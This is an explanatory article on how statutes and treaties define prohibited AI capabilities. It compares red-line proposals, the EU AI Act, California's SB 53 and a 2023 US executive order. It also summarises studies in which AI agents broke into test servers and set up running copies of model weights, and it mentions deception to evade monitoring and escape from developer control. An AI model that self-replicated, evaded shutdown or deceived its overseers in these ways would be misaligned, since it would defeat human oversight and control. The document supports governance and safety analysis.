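# Writing legally precise definitions of prohibited AI capabilities

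## What a legal definition of a forbidden capability has to do

A legal definition of a prohibited AI capability is the part of a statute or treaty that determines which AI systems a ban covers. Scientists, campaigners and some lawmakers have proposed bans on AI systems that can copy themselves without permission, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or escape human control. Most of these proposals are about a sentence long. One of the best known comes from a March 2024 meeting of AI researchers in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human ...".

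The statement is a recommendation, but if a parliament enacted that sentence as written, it would be unclear which systems it covered. A coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself, can copy any file it can access, so it can copy itself if somebody stores its model files where it can access them. An AI company may let its current model write much of the training code for the next one, having approved this in general, though perhaps no employee has looked at the particular change that made the new model better. A developer and an inspector could reasonably disagree about whether these systems were lawful, and the sentence would give a court little help in deciding.

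### The parts of a prohibition

Drafters build a prohibition from a few standard parts: an operative verb, a defined term, a threshold, a mental element, exceptions, and a body that decides whether someone has broken it.

The verb in a prohibition names the forbidden act and so determines who can commit it. "Develop" covers a company while it is still training a model. "Deploy" covers the company only once it puts the model into service, and "use" applies to the customer. "Possess" would apply to anyone who keeps a copy of the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The Beijing sentence has no such verb. Its subject is the AI system, which a court cannot fine or imprison, so a drafter would have to name a person. The developer is the obvious choice because the scientists wrote elsewhere in the statement that developers should bear the burden of showing that their systems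 will not cross the lines.

The defined term identifies what the ban covers ("AI system", "copy"), and the threshold sets how much is too much. Under the Beijing line on weapons, no AI system should substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction, and the threshold is the word "substantially". That word needs a baseline for comparison, because a model may add a great deal to what a novice could do using a public library and almost nothing to what a trained virologist could do.

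The mental element is what the accused must have known or intended. It matters here because developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it after training. If the law requires intent, a company that never looked for a dangerous ability is not guilty. Removing the mental element would make a company guilty even if it looked carefully and missed the ability. Drafters can instead require that the company knew of the ability or should have found it with reasonable testing, but then somebody has to decide what testing is reasonable.

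An exception permits conduct that the rest of the definition would prohibit. The exception in the Beijing sentence is "explicit human approval and assistance", and the "and" makes it narrow because approval alone would not be enough. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and other members of one of the Forum's councils include a more tentative exception. They say AI systems must not physically attack humans, except "possibly" in authorised settings such as military uses that comply with the laws of war. The Beijing scientists envisaged domestic regulators as the deciding body, with an international audit to check that national rules meet a global standard.

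The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil-society campaign that began in 2025, has published a list of example prohibitions on its website. Five of them, taken apart in this way, look like this:

| Example | Forbidden act | Systems covered | Threshold words | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Development and deployment | Systems capable of replicating or improving themselves | "Significantly" (for improvement only) | Explicit human authorisation |
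| Weapons of mass destruction | Deployment | Systems that facilitate the development of such weapons, or that violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions | None | None |
| Cyberattack | "Uncontrolled release" | Agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure | Three listed minimum cases | Controlled release, by implication |
| Persuasion | Deployment | Persuasive systems used to manipulate large populations | "Demonstrably exceed human expert levels" | None |
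| Termination | Development | Systems that humans cannot immediately shut down | Loss of "meaningful human control" | None |

The differences are large and may not be intentional. Under the weapons example, a company could train a system able to design a pathogen and keep it in-house without breaking the ban, because only deployment is forbidden. Under the self-replication example, the breach happens during development, possibly before anyone has run a test. None of the five has a mental element or names a body to apply it. The campaign deals with enforcement separately, suggesting a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

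### What the words catch and what they miss

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone competent tries to make it do so, while a propensity is what it tends to do unprompted or in ordinary use. A model might be able to copy its weights to a rented server when a researcher gives it the tools and the instruction, yet never attempt this in millions of ordinary conversations. Only a ban on the capability would cover that model. The Beijing scientists wrote that systems should not be "able to" copy themselves, which refers to a capability. The World Economic Forum group wrote that systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", which refers to conduct. The two texts address the same worry but would forbid different systems.

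Many of these abilities are also dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. An explanation of how a virus enters a cell is as useful to a medical student as to a would-be attacker. Russell and the other council members conceded that their own line against advising on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and existing knowledge, neither of which is a property of the AI system.

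Dual use is one reason a definition can be over-inclusive, covering conduct the rule was not meant to reach, or under-inclusive, missing conduct it was meant to reach. A definition can easily be both. In December 2025 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London to discuss red lines. According to its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, one proposal that gained support there was an outright ban on "autonomous real-time updating of model weights". Read literally, this would outlaw a spam filter that retrains itself on each morning's mail. The participants were discussing the danger of runaway self-improvement, but the ban would not cover a laboratory where AI systems design a more capable successor and train it as a separate model.

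The same error can emerge over time. Researchers at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which runs the Global Call with The Future Society, point out that OpenAI was nervous about releasing its GPT-2 language model, and that banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would in hindsight probably have been a mistake.

### Rules and standards

Legislators also choose whether to fix the meaning of a law in advance or leave it to be decided case by case. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the legislature has already settled what it requires. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and a court works out what it required after the accident. Rules give fair warning and are easy to apply, but they become outdated and encourage people to stop just short of the limit. Standards can keep up with a changing technology, but they leave developers to guess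 what is required and give great discretion to whoever decides. Where the penalty is criminal, a court may refuse to apply a standard that is too vague. The Beijing statement has elements of both. Whether a human explicitly approved a copy is close to a yes-or-no question, while the statement's ban on AI systems "unduly" increasing their power is a very open standard.

This choice is separate from when the state steps in. The World Economic Forum group distinguished ex ante regulation, such as licensing and certification before a system goes into service, from ex post regulation, such as fines and liability after a breach. A licensing office or a court can apply either a vague standard or a precise rule. The group leaned towards ex ante measures for the gravest harms. Such measures need more careful wording, because an official has to approve or reject a system that has not yet done anything.

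The group also proposed three properties that a good red line should have: the behaviour should be well-defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the line should hold across contexts, places and times. It said that three of its nine candidate lines, those on weapons advice, defamation and discrimination, do not fully meet these tests. The line on weapons advice is not clear enough, even though hardly anyone disputes that such advice is unacceptable, so wide support for a ban evidently does not make it easy to write.

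*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests a possible middle way between rules and standards. It proposes drawing one boundary around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another around behaviour that is definitely not, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. The post tries this on power-seeking, which raises the question of whether giving a persuasive answer counts, or acquiring more computing power for a harmless task. Its trial definition is an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An assistant that installs a software library to finish its work might meet that definition, at least until "substantially" is defined. Self-replication should be easier to define, according to the post, because it involves identifiable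 actions and outcomes.

### From Beijing to the United Nations

The Beijing meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024. FAR.AI, the research organisation whose Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI, described it in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. On the second day they presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically. Besides replication and power-seeking, the statement set red lines on weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Its signatories knew that the lines could not yet serve as law or tests, and called for methods to "operationalize" them before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one.

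The Global Call followed on 22 September 2025, during the opening weeks of the UN General Assembly's session. Its more than 300 prominent signatories now include former heads of state and Nobel laureates. They urge governments to agree internationally on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The Call contains no red lines. Its website gives examples in a list of frequently asked questions, but the organisers say there that they endorse none in particular and that the definitions must come out of "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". CeSIA has since asked other researchers to help draft the definitions. It wants "legally-precise language" that a legislature or treaty conference could use immediately, with a mechanism for updating the technical details as the science changes.

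Governments have not reached the agreement that the Call asked for, despite their growing attention to AI, and as of early December 2026 the deadline is less than four weeks away. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in this autumn's General Assembly debate, up from 5 four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents, but the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced systems and possibly an international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

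In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). A framework that took the full year would come almost a year after the Call's deadline. Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation means agreeing on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An international definition of a forbidden capability would need both the baselines and the methods.

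The experts in London had partly expected this. Many of them preferred to work through existing coalitions and legal mechanisms rather than wait for an ambitious treaty, and they favoured methods such as model laws that each jurisdiction could adapt. Precise wording is more urgent with this approach, because a judge can be applying a domestic statute within months.

### Are the examples lines at all?

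Some readers of the Call doubt that it identifies any red lines. One critic on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety write, found almost none of the campaign's examples "particularly red and clear". The critic took a red line to be an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed. But AI systems arguably help with weapons development already, states already use AI for mass surveillance, and AI systems already pass for humans. On self-replication, models keep getting better at the relevant tests, with no obvious point at which to draw a line. The critic then parodied the campaign with three invented red lines, including a ban on AI systems that threaten the jobs of "any substantial fraction of the population", and could not see how the campaign's examples differed from them in kind. The critic worried that signatories had unknowingly endorsed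 very different things.

Another commenter picked out self-improvement. AI companies already use AI to write code and run evaluations, so a ban would need some measure of how autonomous their research has become. A human who merely rubber-stamps the AI's decisions might not slow anything down. The Future Society reports that the experts in London thought AI-driven self-improvement had already begun, which makes any chosen limit contentious.

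Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director and a lead organiser of the Call, replied that exact wording is "pretty finicky and must emerge from a dedicated negotiation process". He wrote that putting a specific line into the Call would probably have ended the project, and that the core team was itself unsure of the wording. He thought some versions would have done more harm than good. He granted that there is a grey area around AI behaviours but argued that a threshold is still possible. His example was nuclear and aviation safety, which work with a figure such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. He thought having a number matters more than whether it has one zero more or less. He would keep the technical details out of the treaty text and leave them to an expert body that revises them from time to time.

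Segerie is right that the law often draws arbitrary lines, and some, such as voting ages, work well enough. But age is easy to measure. His reactor comparison works only if someone can estimate the relevant probability. Engineers can do this for reactors because they have long records of pump and valve failures, but nobody has a comparable record for the chance that a given model helps a given stranger build a weapon. The critic's complaint therefore holds against the current list, though it does not show that better wording is impossible.

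The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines have since made their cyber example more specific. The version the critic quoted banned only the uncontrolled release of "cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The version now on the Call's website adds three minimum cases. One is the discovery and exploitation of zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about, at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". That is closer to something an inspector could check, but the inspector would still have to ask whose patching cycles count and over what period.

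## What the prohibition attaches to: a capability, a use or a result

A law on AI can prohibit a capability, a use of that capability, or a harmful result. Many countries regulate firearms in all three ways. They forbid civilians to own a machine gun, whatever the owner means to do with it. They also forbid people to carry an ordinary rifle into a school, and they punish anyone who kills with it. Whether an AI law prohibits the capability, the use or the result determines how early the authorities can step in and what they have to prove.

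Most of the Global Call's examples concern capabilities, but legislatures have mostly written rules about uses and results.

### Uses: Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act contains the best-known list of AI bans in force. It originally named eight practices, and these bans have applied since February 2025. Two cover systems that manipulate people covertly or exploit their age, disability or poverty. Five others ban social scoring, predicting from someone's personality alone that they will commit a crime, scraping the internet indiscriminately for faces to fill a recognition database, reading emotions at work or school, and sorting people by race, politics or sexuality from their biometric data. The last restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places.

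Seven of the eight bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbid placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The eighth, on live facial recognition, forbids only the use. A company may build such a system and sell it to the police, who may then use it only for listed purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim. None of the eight bans prevents a laboratory from training a model with the relevant ability. Whether a use is lawful can also depend on the setting. An employer may not use software to read the emotions of staff, except for medical or safety reasons, but a film studio could use the same software on the audience at a test screening.

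The ban on manipulation shows how much a rule about use can depend on results. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, breaks the ban into conditions, and an authority has to establish every one. Somebody must have marketed the system, put it into service or used it. The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

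The phrase about objective or effect lets the authority prove either one. If a betting company's emails show that it built a chatbot to stop gamblers from quitting, the authority can prove the objective even if most gamblers quit anyway. Without such emails, it can try to prove the effect from the gamblers' behaviour. The word "purposefully" complicates this. A chatbot that a company trains to keep people talking may learn to manipulate them without anyone intending it, and the company could then argue that the techniques were not purposeful.

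The European Commission approved draft guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. According to the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the aim was to increase legal clarity and help authorities apply the bans uniformly, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. They are well over 100 pages long (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), so even bans on fairly familiar uses needed a lot of explanation.

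### The 2026 ban on "nudifiers"

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two prohibited practices to Article 5. It bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission had proposed neither ban. The Council and the European Parliament each introduced a version during the negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and the final text sets out what triggers the prohibition in more detail than either version. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

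The detail was necessary because many ordinary image generators could produce such pictures if their makers did nothing to prevent it. The amendment therefore sets different tests for providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use it. A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, while a deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose.

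A provider with no such intention is also in breach if the system's design, training or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

This comes close to a ban on a capability, but the preamble to the amendment leaves providers free to develop the technical ability to generate and alter images. It also lists measures that could keep a capable system lawful, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers will therefore have to do more as safeguards improve, without any change to the law.

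A drafter could borrow this structure for more dangerous abilities. A treaty might forbid companies from releasing a system if help with making a nerve agent is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the safeguards are inadequate. Compliance would be harder to check. An inspector can test an image generator with a photograph and recognise a forbidden picture at once, but cannot tell just by reading a chatbot's recipe for a nerve agent whether it would work.

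Enforcement is not easy even for pictures. Breaches can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Yet Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that most of the biggest nudifier sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect, and that it was impossible to verify their safeguards. One day is too short to judge the ban, but verifying safeguards will remain a problem.

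### Prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

The EU is not unusual in regulating uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of the EU and nineteen national jurisdictions, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. It covers places that matter as markets or regional rule-makers but host no developer of frontier models, which excludes the United States and China.

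In June and July 2026, the researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms everywhere. They worked from the original legal texts, used AI tools to help extract much of the material, and asked outside experts to check the findings for each jurisdiction. The 101 documents they collected include binding law, guidance, national strategies and bills that have not passed.

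The researchers found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI and classed each by whether it targeted a capability, a use or an outcome:

- 90 concerned a use. About half of these were in binding law.
- 24 concerned a capability. A fifth of these were in binding law, which is about five.
- 13 concerned an outcome.

None of the 127 prohibitions specified the level of capability at which it would take effect. Only one covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covered offensive cyber capability. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions came from the United Arab Emirates.

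The rules on loss of control have little wording in common. Emirati ethics documents rule out AI systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in New South Wales refers to limits on self-replication and to real-time kill switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. A negotiator looking for national practice to build on would find four different kinds of obligation. Schwab and colleagues also found that 56% of all the prohibitions did not mention who would notice a breach.

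These figures cover only jurisdictions that the researchers picked by hand, and they leave out military and national security rules. The researchers made one record for each section of a document, so a long code counts for more than a short criminal statute. Some rules are also hard to classify, such as the nudifier ban, which refers to both purpose and capabilities. But uses outnumber capabilities by almost four to one, so reversing that would take a lot of reclassification.

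The choice of countries probably explains part of the gap. A country with no frontier developer cannot easily regulate how companies train frontier models, but it can regulate how people use them on its territory.

### Results: the laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, which has frontier developers, enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines its central term, "catastrophic risk", as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer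 or user.

SB 53 defines the risk by its result, so the legislature did not have to decide how good at chemistry a model must be to count as dangerous. It left that decision to the companies. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish, and comply with, a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model above some threshold, releasing one would break the law. But SB 53 does not require this commitment, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

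The other main duties also concern information. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any risk assessments for models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four types of incident require actual harm. The other type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

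New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has a similar structure. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

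These three laws impose duties to disclose and report and, in Illinois, to undergo audits, but none of them bans a capability. A company that finds that its model can help people make chemical weapons may keep the model and even release it, as long as the company meets those duties, follows its own framework and does not mislead anyone about the risk. New York came closest to a ban. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that clause.

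### Capabilities: the 2023 executive order

The US federal government had a definition based on capability from October 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were applicable in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

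The order required companies developing these models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results, but it did not ban the models either. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting duty depended on a compute threshold, so nobody ever had to use the capability wording to settle a dispute about a particular model.

Safeguards made no difference under this American definition, so a model counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The reason was that anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its refusals by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. The EU took the opposite approach with nudifiers, where a system is lawful if its safeguards are good enough.

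The words "could be easily modified" also cover dangerous abilities that a model does not yet have. Without them, a developer could release a model that was one short training run away from such an ability and truthfully deny that the model had it. But it is unclear for whom the modification must be easy. It might be easy for a company with a hundred engineers and private laboratory data, and impossible for a student with one rented processor. A model outside the definition at release could also fall within it later if somebody publishes a cheaper training method, even though the model has not changed and its developer can no longer recall the copies.

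The EU's phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" raises the same problem. Users of open image models often download small add-on files that change what these models can draw. Installing one takes a few minutes, but someone had to train it first, and the provider of the original model could argue that this training was the significant modification.

A drafter could replace both phrases with a budget, for example by covering any ability that a competent team could add for less than 1% of the original training cost. The figure would be arbitrary, and a developer would have to attempt the modification to find out whether its model was covered, but it could do that before releasing the model.

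### A dangerous ability that nobody has used

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and learns from its own tests that the model could coach a non-expert through making a nerve agent. The model normally refuses such requests, and nobody outside the company has made it help. Article 5 doesn't cover this case, because none of the ten practices it bans concerns weapons. The table compares SB 53 as it stands with bans that a legislature could write by adapting the other texts.

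| Rule | When it first applies | What the authorities must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use, like the nudifier rule for deployers | When somebody uses the model to work on a weapon | That person's purpose |
| Ban on unsafe release, like the nudifier rule for providers | When the company puts the model on the market | That such help is foreseeable and reproducible, and that the safeguards are inadequate |
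| SB 53 | Before or at release, with regular summaries for internal use | That the company failed to publish or report, broke its own framework or misled the public |
| Ban on causing mass casualties | After the attack | That the model contributed to the deaths |
| Ban on the capability, using the 2023 definition | Once the model has the ability, or somebody could easily add it | The ability, or how easily somebody could add it |

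Only the ban on the capability would put the company in breach while the model is still on its own servers. The main evidence would be the company's own test results, which gives companies a reason not to test unless the law also requires them to. The ban would also have to exempt researchers, since anyone studying the model to make it safer would otherwise be holding a prohibited object. SB 53 has a small provision of this kind, under which giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it.

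Suppose the company publishes the weights, and a stranger fine-tunes a copy so that it stops refusing. Under a ban on use, the stranger is liable if they use the copy to work on a weapon, but the company is not. The authorities would have to find the stranger, who may be anonymous or in another country.

Under a rule like the EU's for providers, the company's liability would depend on whether the fine-tuning was a significant technical modification and whether the safeguards were adequate against foreseeable attempts to circumvent them. The preamble to the nudifier ban requires corrective measures after a circumvention only if they are reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. A company that cannot recall its weights might therefore have to do very little. It might also argue that it published a model and not a system, since the AI Act distinguishes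 the two and Article 5 refers only to systems.

If the stranger offers the modified version to others under their own name, they become a provider themselves. If they only run it for personal purposes, they are not a deployer, because the Act's definition of that term excludes personal, non-professional activity. The authorities would then have to rely on criminal law. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, October 2026) recommends that the rules on nudifiers also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

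SB 53 would require a large developer that publishes a model's weights to consider in advance the risk that a stranger might modify the model. The law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification, so the developer has to summarise its assessment of the catastrophic risks when it publishes the weights. The stranger probably has no duties, because a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, a very large amount of computing power to train a model. Fine-tuning counts towards that total, but a small fine-tuning run by the stranger would not come close. If people later died in an attack involving the modified copy, the company that published the weights would probably have to report it after finding out, although it could dispute whether the copy was still one of "its" models.

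A capability ban based on the 2023 definition would cover both the company and the stranger. The company would have been in breach before it published anything, because the model had the ability and refusals do not count. The stranger would be in breach for having the copy. The case is harder if the model could not help with nerve agents until the stranger trained it on chemistry papers. The company's liability would then depend entirely on how the word "easily" is read. A broad reading could stop companies from publishing the weights of any strong general-purpose model, because other people can train such models further in ways the companies cannot predict. A narrow reading would let a company publish a model that needs only a few days of extra training to become dangerous.

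## Defining autonomous replication and escape from control

Lists of AI red lines usually include a ban on systems that copy themselves, because people would struggle to shut down a system with many independent copies. The ban is harder to write than it looks, even though a computer has either made a copy or it hasn't. When companies and academics tested AI systems for this ability in 2024 and 2025, they reached opposite conclusions, largely because they had defined it differently.

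### What counts as a copy

An AI agent consists of the weights, the software that runs them, and a scaffold (or harness), the program that gives the model its instructions and access to tools. A ban on copying the weights, even without the other two parts, would cover an agent that makes a nightly backup of the disk they are stored on, although the backup does nothing until somebody starts it.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), at Fudan University in Shanghai, use a more demanding definition in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The system must create "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality, on a device that it can access. "Running" excludes the backup. "Separated" means that the copy keeps working if somebody switches off the original. Requiring the same functionality excludes a system that installs some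 other model, which Pan and colleagues consider less dangerous because that model could not copy itself.

Separation also excludes agents built on commercial models that customers can reach only over the internet. Such an agent could copy its scaffold to a thousand machines, but every copy would depend on the same company's servers and stop working if the company cut it off. Pan and colleagues excluded these models from their tests for that reason. A legislature could reasonably exclude them too, although the company would have to notice the copies before it could cut them off.

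"Same functionality" is harder to apply. Engineers often compress a model's weights to fit cheaper hardware, which makes the model slightly worse. They also distil models by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The distilled model has new weights and usually does worse on hard tasks, so a definition that requires an exact working copy would miss it, even if an agent had made it in order to spread. "Substantially similar functionality" might include that model, but it might also include the cheaper versions of their models that companies distil for customers.

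A drafter could instead define a copy as any model derived from the original that can also replicate. This definition follows from Pan and colleagues' reason for requiring the same functionality. It would cover a compressed copy or a distilled successor only if that model could replicate further.

Fewer systems would meet such a definition. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether several models could break into a server and set up a copy there. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9 of 47 runs (19%). When it also had to launch the copy against another target, it succeeded in 2 of 32 runs (6%). With so few runs, chance could explain part of the gap.

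### What "itself" means

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did far better in the same tests, succeeding in 29 of 36 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. Both models run on their developers' servers, where the test agents could not reach the weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen's weights instead of their own. Because neither model copied itself, none of these 41 successes would count under a ban on systems that can copy "themselves".

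Opus 4.6 lacked access to its own weights, and that access depends on Anthropic's security. On a literal reading, the same model could therefore be lawful at a company that guards its weights well and unlawful at one that doesn't. A legislature might want that result, because it would give companies a reason to improve their security. If it wants to regulate only the model's abilities, it should require testers to assume that the model can access its weights.

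In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) note that an agent running on an open-weight model could spread by downloading its weights from a public website onto each new machine, instead of transferring them from the previous one. A defendant could argue that the agent had not copied itself, since it had only installed a public file. Defining replication by its result, a second running system with the same weights, would avoid this argument.

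### Servers, money and surviving shutdown

In Fudan's tests, the researchers supplied the second computer. Outside a test, an agent would have to find one, perhaps pay for it, and keep it running while people tried to turn it off. Whether a legal definition includes these steps greatly affects which systems it covers.

The Fudan group first reported success in December 2024, with two open-weight models. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, notes on the study by the blogger bernardogv, reports that Meta's Llama 3.1-70B replicated in 50% of attempts and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B in 90%. In 2025 Pan and colleagues extended the work to 32 systems and gave each ten attempts. They told the systems to replicate but not how, and counted an attempt as successful if the model and its scaffold were running on the target device and responding to queries. Eleven systems succeeded.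 The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own, generally stronger models could complete only a few of the important steps. They had tested the steps separately and had not described their scaffolds in detail, so other researchers could not easily tell whether the models or the test conditions explained the difference.

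RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also examines the steps separately: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, setting up copies and keeping them running. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, with ten tries at each task. Leading models did well at obtaining computing power but had more trouble setting up copies and keeping their access. AISI treats failure on the tasks as evidence that a model probably cannot replicate, but does not claim that a model that passes them all can. A regulator could therefore use RepliBench to clear a model, but would need other evidence to prove a breach.

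METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, set a stricter standard in its 2024 account of "rogue replication", which concerns autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* points out that the Fudan system did not technically meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication, even though it copied its weights and scaffold and adapted its strategy when it ran into errors. By Fudan's criteria, models that anyone could download had already crossed the red line.

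The newest measurements, from 2026, fall between the two. Palisade's agents had to break into their targets, which were deliberately easy. Anthropic's October study looked at whether models could spread across poorly secured household devices such as Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. These tests left out some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

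| Test | What counted as success | What made it easier than the real world | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, Pan and colleagues | A separate running copy with the same functionality | The researchers supplied the second computer | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
| RepliBench, AISI | Completing component tasks | No model had to combine the steps | Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task families |
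| Palisade, Air and colleagues | A copy that answers requests, on a server the agent broke into | Each server had one easy weakness and no defences | Open-weight models copied themselves in 0% to 33% of runs |
| Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman | Replication from start to finish | Some security steps were missing | GLM-5.2 and stronger models could do it |

The leading commercial models are all stronger than GLM-5.2. If a legislature banned the capability and used Anthropic's simplified test, the ban would cover most of the models that companies and programmers now use for demanding work. A definition that includes earning money and resisting shutdown would describe the danger better, but nobody could fully test whether a model meets it without releasing an agent onto the internet and trying to stop it.

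Some experts think the results show less than the word "replication" suggests. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, a business-school technologist whom Live Science interviewed for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, described Palisade's system as "more a worm with a planner attached". Worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, have existed for decades. The comparison is fair for a single run, but Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI agent, unlike a conventional worm, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

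As models have improved, AI companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their own rules. Anthropic originally treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. It downgraded replication to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. Under California's SB 53, a company cannot violate a replication threshold that it has not set for itself.

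### Human approval and broad instructions

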